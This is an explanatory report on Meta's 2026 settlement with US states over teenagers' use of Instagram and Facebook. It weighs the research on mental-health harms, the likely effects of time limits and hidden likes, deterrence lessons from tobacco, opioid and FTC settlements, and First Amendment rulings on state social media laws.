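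After Babel argues that experiments on individuals miss much of the damage. It describes a hypothetical girl who spent five hours a day on Instagram in 2011, when none of her friends had an account. If she quit, she could go back to her old social life. By 2015 most of her friends would have been on Instagram, so quitting could leave her isolated. A girl who never joined would also have lost the time her friends used to spend with her. Comparing users with non-users would then miss a harm that both had suffered.

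This is plausible and a good reason not to treat 0.04 or 0.09 as the full effect. But Braghieri and colleagues' study should capture some of the group effect, because Facebook reached whole colleges at once. Its estimate is still about the same size as the 2018 experiment's. Either the group effect was small, or it grew later, once most teenagers had smartphones.

The psychologist Christopher Ferguson thinks the case for harm is weak. In 2024 he combined 27 experiments on social media use and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and Rausch objected that he had mixed day-long experiments, in which people may miss their apps, with experiments lasting weeks.

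Ferguson (2026), in *The Kids Are All Right Online*, also criticises graphs that show teenage distress rising as smartphones spread, because they often cover only a convenient range of years. US government surveys give this criticism some support, as the share of teenagers who had a major depressive episode fell from 20.8 percent in 2021 to 15.4 percent in 2024, while social media use remained almost universal. But the 2024 figure is close to the level just before the pandemic and nearly twice the level around 2010. Changes in the survey make the comparison rough.

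Some teenagers may benefit from social media. Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (2026) mentions evidence that young people who use social media in moderation report higher well-being than those who don't use it at all. That doesn't prove moderate use is good for them, because teenagers with more friends have more reason to be on Instagram. Meta stresses that teenagers' mental health has many causes and that the effects of its services depend on how they use them.

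Better data might resolve some of the dispute. *Social media use and adolescent mental health*, which surveyed 72 earlier reviews, examined whether findings conflict because many studies are too small. Simply Psychology's *Time Spent on Social Media & Adolescent Mental Health Problems* says that most studies rely on people's memory of their use and measure how long they spent, but not what they were doing. An hour spent arranging to meet a friend counts the same as an hour of videos about extreme dieting.

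Overall, the experiments suggest that social media causes a small average harm. They do not support the claim that it alone caused the rise in teenage depression, and they provide little evidence about its effects on 12-year-olds.

### Children who may fare much worse

The psychologist Mitch Prinstein told Michigan Public that about half of children report at least one symptom of clinical dependency on social media (*Lights out, Instagram off?*, 2026). One symptom does not amount to a disorder, but Prinstein also said that children who struggle to stop report more depression and loneliness over time.

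Age may also matter. Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026) studied Australian students aged 12 to 18 in *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, looking separately at early, middle and late adolescence. Royal Children's Hospital's *Why Early Adolescence Matters* describes Australian research, designed as a hypothetical evaluation of a social media ban, that found the most notable harms among younger adolescents. If younger adolescents are harmed most, much of the effect of a rule for all under-18s will fall on the teenagers who need it least.

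Much of what the public knows about vulnerable teenagers comes from Meta's own research. The most famous finding is from a 2020 presentation that The Wall Street Journal (2021) obtained. Among teen girls who already felt bad about their bodies, 32 percent said Instagram made them feel worse. People often misstate this as a finding that Instagram harms a third of all girls.

Children and Screens' *Social Media Youth Mental Health Research at a Glance* (2026) lists a leaked finding that 13.5 percent of British teen girls said Instagram worsened suicidal thoughts. But the Journal's 2021 report gave a figure of 13 percent only for British teenage users who had reported such thoughts. Meta responded at the time that, for every problem its researchers asked about except body image (11 of 12), more of the girls struggling with that problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

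All these figures depend on teenagers judging what caused their feelings, which is hard for anyone. Children and Screens reports that 28 percent of teenagers say social media has a positive effect on them, but only 11 percent say the same about their peers. Since these teenagers are one another's peers, some must be misjudging the effect on themselves or on others.

In a later internal study, Meta's researchers found that teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram saw more posts that focused on body parts, judged people's figures or touched on disordered eating, according to Reuters' *Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens* (2025). Such posts made up 10.5 percent of what they saw, compared with 3.3 percent for other teenagers. The posts may have made these teenagers feel worse, or Instagram may have shown them more because they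 had lingered on similar ones, but either way the teenagers most likely to be hurt by such posts were seeing more of them.

Meta also ran an experiment, Project Mercury, which began in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted by Carrier Management (2025). The plaintiffs say that Meta then cancelled further work and blamed the result on negative media coverage, while an employee insisted privately that the result was valid. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*. Meta's concern had some basis, because participants in such an experiment know they have quit and some will expect to feel better. But independent experiments, which have the same weakness, have mostly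 found effects in the same direction.

Haidt and Rausch have catalogued 31 internal Meta studies. The sample is skewed because whistleblowers and plaintiffs' lawyers had a strong incentive to choose the most damaging studies. Meta could correct this by publishing the rest. The studies are better evidence of what Meta knew, which mattered for the states' deception claim, than of how much harm Meta did.

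### Time limits and night blocks

The settlement is based on the assumption that teenagers will be better off using Instagram less. Experiments that cap social media use give this some support. In a 2023 study of 220 people aged 17 to 25 with symptoms of anxiety or depression, Helen Thai and colleagues asked one group to limit their social media use to an hour a day. That group averaged 78 minutes, while the comparison group averaged about three hours. After three weeks, the group with the limit felt better about their weight and appearance than the comparison group. But the participants were volunteers who already had symptoms, and the limit covered all their social media, while Meta's covers two apps.

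US teenagers average 4.8 hours a day on social media, according to the World Happiness Report (2026). Much of that time goes to YouTube and TikTok, so many teenagers will never reach the two-hour limit on Meta's apps. The limit will mostly affect heavy Instagram users, who may be the right group to target, but it cannot lower teenagers' average time on social media much.

Whether teenagers can dismiss a time limit matters more than how long the limit is. In 2023 TikTok gave users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day, but they could enter a passcode to continue. NPR reported in 2024 that average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that became public through Kentucky's lawsuit. Teenagers cannot dismiss Meta's limit this way, so TikTok's result is a better guide to the pauses that Meta must show after 60 and 90 minutes than to the limit itself.

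From November 2011, South Korea barred children under 16 from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m., the same six hours as Meta's night block. Changjun Lee and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the law gave teenagers only about a minute and a half more sleep a night. Children could get around it by logging in with a parent's identity number or playing on a phone. South Korea abolished the rule at the start of 2022. Instagram's block will be harder to evade on an account correctly classified as a minor's, but it doesn't cover any other company's apps.

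China imposed stricter rules in 2019, limiting minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days and banning play between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined more than 7 billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had fallen. They could not tell which players were minors, so adults' play might have masked a fall among children.

### Notifications, likes and feeds

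Muting notifications at school is sensible, though the evidence is more about distraction than mental health. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, tracked the phones of about 200 young people in 2023 and found that half received at least 237 notifications a day. About a quarter of notifications arrived during school hours and one in twenty at night. In a 2019 experiment with 237 adults, Nicholas Fitz and colleagues found that people who got notifications in three daily batches felt less stressed, while people who got none became more anxious about missing something, so Meta's exception for direct messages may help.

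The best evidence on like counts is probably Meta's own. Meta began Project Daisy to relieve teenagers' anxiety about likes and to improve its own reputation, according to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center. Platformer reports that the states presented evidence that Meta expected hiding likes to cost it 1 percent of its advertising revenue. Meta maintains that the results were inconclusive. Braghieri and colleagues traced the harm at colleges mainly to unfavorable comparisons with other students, which gives some reason to expect a benefit from hiding likes. But Facebook had no like button then, so students found other ways to compare themselves.

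The settlement does least about the feed. Personalized recommendations remain the default, and a "vanishingly small fraction" of users change such settings, says Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center, in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026). In a 2020 experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched thousands of adults to chronological feeds for three months, and those adults spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. A chronological default might therefore have cut teenagers' use without any timer. But the researchers were studying politics and did not show that the change improved anyone's mental health.

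Meta also has to make the features work. In September 2025 Arturo Béjar, later the states' first witness, joined university researchers and advocacy groups in publishing a test of Instagram's protections for teenagers. They judged 30 of 47 safety tools ineffective or no longer available, and only eight fully effective. Meta said the report misrepresented its tools. Béjar is not neutral, but the auditor could repeat the tests.

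### What has happened in Australia

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required the main platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares what 803 children aged 10 to 15 reported just before the rule took effect and about three months after.

| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
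| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had an Instagram account | 21.6% | 19.3% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Thought most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Had a parent who did not know about their use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The fall in Instagram accounts was small enough to be due to chance. Children's sleep, self-esteem, distress and well-being did not change, and 65.4 percent said the rule had made no difference to them.

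The main problem was enforcement. Amrit Kaur Purba wrote in a commentary quoted by Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's ban, youth still use social media daily* (2026) that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one". Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age.

An independent study, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar result. It followed 408 adolescents and found no clear difference in use between those just under 16 and those just over it. But it was designed to detect a 45-percentage-point gap in daily use, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Daily use did fall among 14- and 15-year-olds, from 78 to 69 percent, while it rose from 80 to 89 percent among those over 16.

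Australia's results so far provide little evidence about whether using less social media would make children healthier, because most children there did not cut their use by much. The results do give reason to doubt Meta's age checks, on which all its limits for teenagers depend.

### A default instead of a ban

Meta's limits could be weaker than a ban, because teenagers keep their accounts and parents can relax the limits. But they are perhaps not much weaker, because a parent must first make the effort to set up supervision. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that fewer than 10 percent of teenagers on Instagram had supervision set up by the end of 2022, so most families will probably keep whatever limits Meta sets.

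A default may also give teenagers less reason to hide their use than a ban does, because a 15-year-old who is allowed two hours has more to lose by opening a fake adult account. In Australia, the share of parents who did not know about their child's use rose by 10 percentage points, and one parent told the commissioner that their child had gone back to the apps "sneakily behind our backs". Children can also watch many platforms without logging in, and protections tied to a teen account do not apply when they do.

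A limit that covers nearly everyone could also ease the group problem that Haidt and Rausch describe. The share of Australian children who thought those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 percent, even though most children were still using it. If enough parents lift Meta's limit, those who keep it will again feel that their child is the only one with a limit.

### Moving to other apps

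Meta argues that TikTok and YouTube need to match its limits. The argument suits Meta's commercial interests, but independent researchers share the concern. Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech expects children who want social media after midnight to go to TikTok or elsewhere.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who spend less time on one platform move to others. In Guess and colleagues' experiment, people with a chronological Instagram feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. Under Australia's rule, children reported more messaging and gaming, and the share using Pinterest, which the rule did not cover, rose from 16.6 to 21.8 percent. But the people who left Facebook in 2018 gained about an hour a day and spent most of it offline.

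If teenagers spend less time on Meta's apps, what they do instead matters as much as how much time they cut. A teenager who swaps an hour of Reels for an hour of TikTok probably gains nothing, but one who spends that hour messaging friends or sleeping may well benefit.

### The data that could settle it

The effects are likely to be small, so only a large study could find them. In the 2025 study, the gain from leaving Instagram was 0.04 standard deviations. Detecting a change of that size would take nearly 10,000 teenagers in each of two groups. Few outside researchers can recruit that many, but Meta has millions of teenage users.

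The settlement also gives researchers ways to measure the effects of the required changes. Florida did not sign, so they could compare its teenagers with those in Georgia and Alabama before and after the limits begin. They could also compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds, who have no limit. The pauses are due about two months before the daily limit, which would help separate their effects. Meta could make a more reliable comparison possible by introducing the limits to randomly chosen teenagers first.

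Any of these studies would need Meta's records of use, including late-night use, and regular surveys of sleep, mood and harmful experiences. They would also need data from phones or other companies, because Meta cannot see how long a teenager spends on TikTok.

The auditor can see Meta's internal data but only has to check compliance. Cooper told Hendrix that the agreement doesn't seem to stop the auditor and the states from adding measures of harm to the work plan, though it doesn't require them to. Outside researchers get no right to the data behind the public summaries.

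Their best hope may be the research foundation that Meta has promised, which would use data from users who consent. Cooper could not find this promise in the agreement, so the states may be unable to enforce it. Relying on consent could also bias the results, because teenagers who volunteer their data may differ from those who spend all night on Instagram and want to hide it.

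## Do large settlements change how companies behave?

A settlement can change a company's behavior by making misconduct unprofitable or by requiring the company to act differently. The payment may also influence other companies, but the requirements bind only the company that signed the settlement. Earlier settlements with tobacco, drug and technology companies suggest that a large payment by itself does little to change behavior.

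### When a penalty deters

In the standard model, which the economist Gary Becker published in 1968, a company that cares only about profit will break the law if it expects to gain more than the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. If the company sees a 10 percent chance of a $10 billion penalty, its expected cost is $1 billion, so the threat deters it only from conduct worth less than that.

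Keeping like counts visible on Instagram may have been worth about $840 million a year to Meta. The states' evidence about Project Daisy suggested that hiding them would have cost 1 percent of Meta's advertising revenue, which was about $84 billion in 2020. Suppose a company expects to gain $5 billion over several years from keeping such a feature, and the penalty is the $12.1 billion Meta has guaranteed. The table shows how likely the penalty must be to deter the company, with all amounts valued at the time of the decision and later payments discounted at 5 percent a year.

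| When and how the company pays | Cost to the company | Probability needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, with no delay | $12.1 billion | 41% |
| In ten yearly instalments | $9.3 billion | 54% |
| In instalments, after a five-year legal fight | $7.3 billion | 69% |
| The same, with $0.7 billion in tax relief | $6.7 billion | 74% |

Probably no one at Meta in 2020 thought such a penalty was 74 percent likely, because courts had dismissed most lawsuits over how platforms worked. At a 10 percent probability, the expected cost would have been about $0.7 billion, far less than the gain. The example simplifies a lot, since like counts also brought in revenue from adults and the settlement covers much more than likes.

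A company making the same decision in 2027 will probably put the odds of having to pay much higher, because three juries found against Meta in 2026. Those higher odds may deter it more than the size of the settlement. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the certainty of getting caught deters people from crime more than the severity of the punishment. He was writing about individuals, but a company that expects never to pay also has little reason to care how large the penalty is.

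### What the model leaves out

Insurance can weaken a penalty's deterrent effect, though probably not much in Meta's case. California bars insurers from covering penalties or restitution in the kind of consumer protection case its attorney general brought.

Becker's model also treats a company as one person, but the executive who approves a feature may earn a bonus from it and leave long before the lawsuit. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that many of the deceptive statements in New Mexico's data privacy case came from Mark Zuckerberg or Sheryl Sandberg, the former chief operating officer. The judge ordered only the company to pay. Shareholders did sue Meta's leaders personally over Cambridge Analytica. They sought $8 billion on the company's behalf and settled in 2025 for $190 million.

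Shareholders usually pressure executives by threatening to replace them, but Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reports that Meta worried his share of the votes could drop to about 53 percent or lower if he had to sell stock to pay a proposed tax. At 53 percent, he could still outvote all other shareholders combined.

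A damaged reputation can cost a company more than a fine. Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues found in 2008 that companies caught falsifying their accounts lost over seven times as much from damage to their reputations as they paid in legal penalties. But a 2005 study by Karpoff and other colleagues found almost no such loss for companies that broke environmental laws. A plausible reason is that investors stop trusting a company that lies to them, while a polluting factory's customers may not care much about the people who live near it.

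Meta looks more like the factory, because its paying customers are advertisers and they have not left. Xinhua reports that in the quarter when Meta settled, its advertising revenue was 26 percent higher than a year earlier and its daily users had grown by 3 percent. Those figures are worldwide, so American teenagers could have become warier of Instagram without changing the totals much.

Lawsuits also bring out internal documents, which other plaintiffs can use. This could discourage companies from studying the harm their products do. Much of the evidence against Meta came from its own research on teenagers, and a company that never does such research has less to hand over. Requiring companies to measure harm would counter that incentive better than a larger fine would.

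### How the tobacco settlement reduced smoking

In November 1998, 46 states settled with the four largest cigarette makers, which agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to keep paying after that. The yearly amount falls when the companies sell fewer cigarettes, so the settlement works like a tax on each pack. The largest companies immediately raised their prices by 45 cents a pack, or about 20 percent. Economists generally estimate that a 10 percent price rise cuts cigarette consumption by about 4 percent, and by more among teenagers. By that estimate, this increase alone would have cut overall consumption by about 8 percent.

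Smokers therefore paid most of the cost. The economists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer predicted this in 1998, when they analyzed an earlier version of the deal and described it largely as a tax that would cost the companies little. The settlement reduced smoking without punishing the companies much.

The marketing limits worked less well. The companies took down their billboards and gave up cartoon characters and branded clothing, but their spending on advertising and promotion rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003, according to the FTC. Most of the increase went to discounts that made cigarettes cheaper. Charles King and Michael Siegel found in 2001 that advertising for brands popular with young people, in magazines with many young readers, had barely changed, going from $58.5 million in 1998 to $59.6 million in 2000.

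Even so, youth smoking fell quickly. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 36.4 percent of high school students smoked in 1997 and 21.9 percent in 2003. States were also raising cigarette taxes in those years, so the settlement accounts for only part of the decline.

The settlement also paid for a national advertising campaign called "truth", which told teenagers how the tobacco industry had tried to manipulate them. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the campaign accounted for about 22 percent of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002, or about 1.6 percentage points. That was a large effect for a small part of the settlement money. But most of the campaign's funding ended after 2003, because the companies had to keep funding it only if those in the settlement together held at least 99.05 percent of the market, and their share was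 below that.

The states spent little of their own share on similar work. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, calculated that the states would collect $25.9 billion from the tobacco settlement and tobacco taxes in the 2024 budget year and spend 2.8 percent of it on preventing smoking and helping smokers quit. Matthew Lawrence, a law professor who spoke to Hendrix, recalled that some tobacco money went to police gymnasiums. He was disappointed that the states could spend Meta's money just as freely.

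Many states also came to rely on the cigarette makers' income, and some sold bonds to be repaid from future settlement payments. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes, and the company warned that the bond required to appeal might stop it from paying the states. More than 30 states, which had sued Philip Morris themselves in the 1990s, then asked the judge to reduce the bond.

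Meta's instalments do not depend on how much teenagers use Instagram, which protects the states from relying on teenage scrolling for revenue as they came to rely on smoking. But linking payments to cigarette sales was the feature of the tobacco settlement that did most to reduce smoking. Apart from the contingent part, Meta owes the same amount whether the average teenager spends ten minutes or two hours a day on its apps, so the payments give it no reason to reduce that time.

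### Opioids and e-cigarettes

Purdue Pharma made OxyContin, a powerful opioid painkiller. In 2007 a Purdue company and three executives pleaded guilty to charges over misleading claims about how addictive the drug was, and paid a total of $634.5 million. The executives got probation and community service. US sales of OxyContin reached about $3 billion in 2010. In 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty again, to federal felonies committed between 2007 and 2017. Even convicting executives did not end the company's misconduct, perhaps because the drug earned so much and nobody went to prison.

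McKesson, which distributes drugs to pharmacies, paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders. It paid $150 million in 2017 over similar failures. The later settlement suspended its sales of controlled drugs from warehouses in four states and required it to have an independent monitor.

The states wrote better terms into their opioid settlements from 2021 onward. Three distributors, including McKesson, and the drug maker Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $26 billion, and state and local governments must spend at least 85 percent of it to address the epidemic. The distributors must also send their shipment data to an independent clearinghouse, which can reveal a pharmacy that spreads suspicious orders among several suppliers. Overdose deaths fell by about 27 percent in 2024, according to the CDC, but most of the deaths involved illegally made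 fentanyl, so the fall is weak evidence of whether the settlements worked.

Juul's e-cigarettes are a closer comparison to Instagram because teenagers were central to the case. Juul settled with the states in 2022 and 2023, agreeing to pay more than $1 billion and to stop marketing to young people. Vaping among high school students fell from 27.5 percent in 2019 to 14.1 percent in 2022 and 7.8 percent in 2024, according to the National Youth Tobacco Survey. Most of that fall came before the main settlements. Juul had already withdrawn its sweet flavors, Congress had raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21, and schools had closed during the pandemic.

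By 2023 the most popular brand among young vapers was Elf Bar, a disposable e-cigarette that Juul's settlements did not cover. This supports Meta's argument that rules for one company may send teenagers to another. But teenage vaping fell overall, so many teenagers who might have used Juul must have quit or never started, rather than choosing another brand.

### Facebook's earlier promises to the FTC

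Facebook settled with the FTC in 2012 over charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowed others to see it. It paid no fine but agreed to stop misleading users and to have an outside firm assess its privacy program every two years for 20 years.

In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken that order, partly by letting apps collect data about users' friends. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter terms, which took effect in 2020. The fine was about 9 percent of the previous year's revenue. Meta's maximum payment to the states is a similar share, 8.5 percent of its 2025 revenue, but it has ten years to pay.

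The 2020 order probably changed Facebook more than the fine did. Zuckerberg had to certify personally that the company was complying, and could face criminal penalties for a false certification. Meta said in January 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy program since 2019. That is well above the fine, though some of the spending would have been necessary anyway.

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had broken the new order too. The agency said an independent assessor had found "several gaps and weaknesses" in Meta's privacy program (quoted in Axios' *The FTC wants to ban Meta from monetizing youth data*, 2023). It also accused Meta of misleading parents about Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13. Meta had promised that children could talk only to contacts their parents had approved, but some children could reach other people in group chats and video calls.

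The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from the data of users under 18, and to stop it from launching new products until the assessor approved its privacy program. Meta called this a political stunt and argued that the agency had no power to rewrite the order. The commissioners rejected that argument in the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2024). Meta also went to federal court, where a judge ruled that he had no continuing authority over the agreement. An appeals court then revived Meta's challenge, as MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions* reports.

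The government asked the judge in April 2026 to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop the proceedings (MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). In November Meta's lawyer was still arguing that only the court could oversee the settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). The two sides have spent more than three years disputing who may change the order, and the FTC has not yet imposed the restrictions it proposed.

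The states' agreement avoids some of this trouble because the courts keep control of it. But Meta could still fight for years over whether it had broken one of the vaguer terms, and such a delay would matter more because the time limits last only five years.

### Repeat offenders

The FTC has accused other technology companies besides Meta of breaking earlier promises. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 and Twitter paid $150 million in 2022, both over alleged violations of 2011 orders. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, reported that 10 to 20 percent of major corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before.

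These cases do not prove that settlements fail. A large company has many chances to break the law, and regulators watch it more closely once it is under an order. It is also hard to count the companies that changed their behavior and so never returned to court. Meta's other large settlements dealt with different claims from the states' case. They include $725 million over user privacy in 2023 and $1.4 billion over biometric data in Texas in 2024, both listed in Fortune's *Meta pays the ultimate price* (2026).

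A smaller case in Washington State is stronger evidence against Meta. In 2018 Facebook paid $238,000 to settle claims that it had not kept the records on political advertisers that state law requires. The state sued again in 2020. In 2022 a judge found 822 intentional violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $24.6 million, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. The 2018 payment was far too small to matter to Facebook. The 2022 penalty was about a hundred times larger but still equaled only about two hours of the company's revenue.

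### Do independent monitors work?

PwC, one of the largest accounting firms, assessed Facebook under the 2012 order. Its report for the two years to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Facebook learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data, but the public did not learn the scale of the problem until 2018.

A monitor who depends on the company for work has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a 2013 study of 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other teams to check some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was over the legal limit. The plants also cut their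 pollution, which suggests that honest reports changed their behavior.

There is much less research on monitors at large companies. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office complained that the Justice Department had no measures of whether its agreements with companies, many of which included monitors, reduced crime. A 2016 review by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues of 58 studies of corporate offending found little sign that punishment alone worked. Regular inspections combined with advice did better, and combining several approaches seemed to work best.

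By these standards, the auditor in the Meta agreement should be better than PwC was, because it also answers to the states. But Meta can veto the choice of auditor, so a firm that wants the job, or similar work from other technology companies later, has a reason not to seem too tough. The states could reduce this problem by hiring a second team to repeat some of the auditor's tests without warning.

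Lawrence worries instead that the states' committee will not know enough to question the auditor. He cites the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. In 1994 it recommended letting an industry regulate itself only if the agency in charge had the expertise to check the results. He told Hendrix he would prefer an agency with a hundred staff.

### What Meta's share price shows

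Meta's shares rose about 1 percent on the day of the settlement. A share price responds to the difference between the news and what investors already expected, so the rise does not prove that the penalty was too small, though critics often treat it as proof and TechCentral.ie's *Meta's US settlement puts social media industry on notice* (2026) describes investors as unbothered. The News International's *Meta's stock rose after an $18bn settlement* (2026) attributes the rise to two features of the deal: it ended a trial in which the states had threatened to seek up to $1.4 trillion, and it left Meta's ad targeting unchanged.

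At Meta's market value of about $1.5 trillion, a 1 percent rise is worth $15 billion. The guaranteed payments are worth about $9.3 billion in today's money. If the settlement caused the whole rise, investors must previously have expected the states' claims to cost Meta about $24 billion. In that case, the lawsuit had already lowered Meta's share price, and the settlement reversed part of that loss. But Meta's shares often move by 1 percent for no obvious reason, so the settlement's effect could have been zero or slightly negative.

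The share price that day reflected how the penalty compared with investors' fears, so the rise doesn't show whether the penalty will deter anyone. That depends on how large it is relative to the profit from the conduct. The rise does suggest that investors did not expect the time limits to seriously damage Meta's business. Meta seemed to agree, since it left its other financial forecasts for 2026 unchanged, but those forecasts don't cover the period when the limits apply, which starts in 2027.

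In its privacy case against Meta, New Mexico asked for $35 billion to $40 billion and argued that the company would change only if the penalty affected its stock (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, about 1.4 percent of its market value, and its shares traded 2 percent higher that day.

Investors had reason to be relieved even then. In September the jury had found almost 44 million violations, which allowed a penalty of $219.5 billion at $5,000 each. The judge cut that by 89 percent. Investors may also expect Meta to win its appeal. If it loses, the delay will increase what it owes, because the penalty grows by 15 percent a year. Hendricks reports that New Mexico's attorney general expects an appeal to take three or four years, which would add $11 billion to $15 billion.

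### Which of Meta's promises are most likely to hold

Cigarette billboards disappeared because anyone could see whether one was still up. Meta will probably comply with the overnight block and hidden like counts because violations would also be easy to see. The agreement also requires Meta to decide at least 90 percent of covered reports of harmful content within six hours, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Settlement With State Attorneys General* (2026). Compliance with that deadline is easy to measure too, but Meta could meet it by making worse decisions.

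The bigger risk is that Meta will follow the rules but seek teenagers' attention elsewhere, much as cigarette makers shifted their marketing budgets into discounts. For example, Meta could invest more in messaging and long videos, which do not count toward the two-hour limit. The auditor should therefore track teenagers' total time on the apps, including time on exempt features.

Meta may also use the settlement to defend itself. Lawrence expects that if Meta is sued in five or ten years, it will argue that it did everything the settlement required. If that argument succeeded, the settlement's minimum requirements would become the most anyone could demand of the company. A court would not have to accept the argument, but a jury might find it persuasive.

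Stronger supervision would cost the states little. If a specialist costs $200,000 a year, the hundred staff Lawrence wants would cost $20 million a year, less than 2 percent of Meta's guaranteed yearly payment.

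## Should such rules come from settlements or from legislation?

In 2025 Virginia passed a law limiting children to one hour a day on each social media app by default, and a federal court blocked it. Under the August agreement, teenagers in Virginia will get a two-hour limit on Meta's apps anyway, and Meta has given up its right to object. The states obtained several rules this way that legislatures had tried and failed to impose, mostly because of the First Amendment.

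### How the courts have treated state laws

A judge hearing a First Amendment challenge first decides how strictly to examine the law, and that choice often determines who wins. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) describes the main standards. A law that restricts speech because of its content faces strict scrutiny, so the state needs a compelling reason and must tailor the law narrowly. A law that burdens speech regardless of content faces intermediate scrutiny, so it must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A law that doesn't restrict speech at all needs only a conceivable rational basis.

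In June 2025 the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law that requires adult websites to check visitors' ages, and upheld it. The ruling helps states less in regulating social media, because it concerned sexual material that states may lawfully keep from minors, while teenagers have a right to see most of what is on Instagram.

Many social media laws failed because of the sites they exempted. Georgia's long list of exemptions, as the judge read it, covered everything from a newspaper to the chat service Discord, and applying it meant looking at each site's content. A judge in Arkansas objected that exempting sites without user posts favored film studios over "the TikTok chef". Roll Call's *Kids online safety push faces First Amendment hurdles* (2026) reports that laws in Louisiana, Nebraska and Virginia failed partly because of similar definitions.

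Parental consent requirements also did badly in court in these states. The Louisiana judge pointed out that a boy without consent could not ask for homework help on a mathematics forum, while a boy with consent could still see harmful posts. When Virginia argued that parents weren't using the controls platforms already offered, the court answered that the state could advertise those controls.

Two appeals courts have since been more sympathetic to such laws, each by two votes to one. Florida bars children under 14 from having accounts and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. The majority found that this law did not depend on content and that the state had tailored it by age. In Ohio's case, the majority held that a consent requirement survived even strict scrutiny because it was only a "marginal burden". The Supreme Court will probably have to resolve the disagreement.

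California's law on addictive feeds produced the ruling closest to the terms of the Meta agreement. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the law, and the Ninth Circuit decided most of the issues in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* in September 2025. The court blocked the rule that hid like counts from minors by default, holding that it singled out speech by its content and was not the least restrictive way to protect minors' mental health. It let California require private accounts for minors because that rule applied regardless of what a post was about.

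The judges also left the law's restrictions on personalized feeds in force but did not rule that they were constitutional. NetChoice had challenged the restrictions as a whole without showing how each company's algorithm worked, and some algorithms may express a company's views while others only respond to clicks. Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own lawsuits two months later.

In March 2026 the same court lifted much of an injunction against another California law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code, which regulates how platforms collect and use children's data. According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026), the judges again criticized NetChoice for bringing a broad challenge with too little evidence. States may therefore have more room to regulate data and default settings than the earlier losses suggested.

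The table compares terms of the Meta agreement with what happened to similar state laws.

| What Meta accepted for teenagers | What happened to a similar law |
|---|---|
| Two hours a day by default | A court blocked Virginia's one-hour limit |
| Hidden like counts | The Ninth Circuit blocked California's rule |
| Muted notifications at night and during school | A trial judge blocked California's restriction, and the state did not appeal |
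| Private accounts by default | The Ninth Circuit let California enforce its rule |
| The choice of a non-personalized feed | The Ninth Circuit left California's stricter rule in force |
| Age checks for all users | The Ninth Circuit said it was too early to rule on California's, due in 2027 |

A legislature would have struggled to keep the first three terms in force. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had also held that Section 230 barred the states' unfairness claims over like counts and notifications, so the states could not easily have won those terms at trial either.

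### What Meta gave up, and what it kept

A company can waive its own constitutional rights. In the agreement, Meta waives its right to challenge the terms but keeps its right to challenge laws. Meta will therefore, under the agreement, hide like counts from teenagers in California, while its trade association keeps the injunction against a California law that required the same thing.

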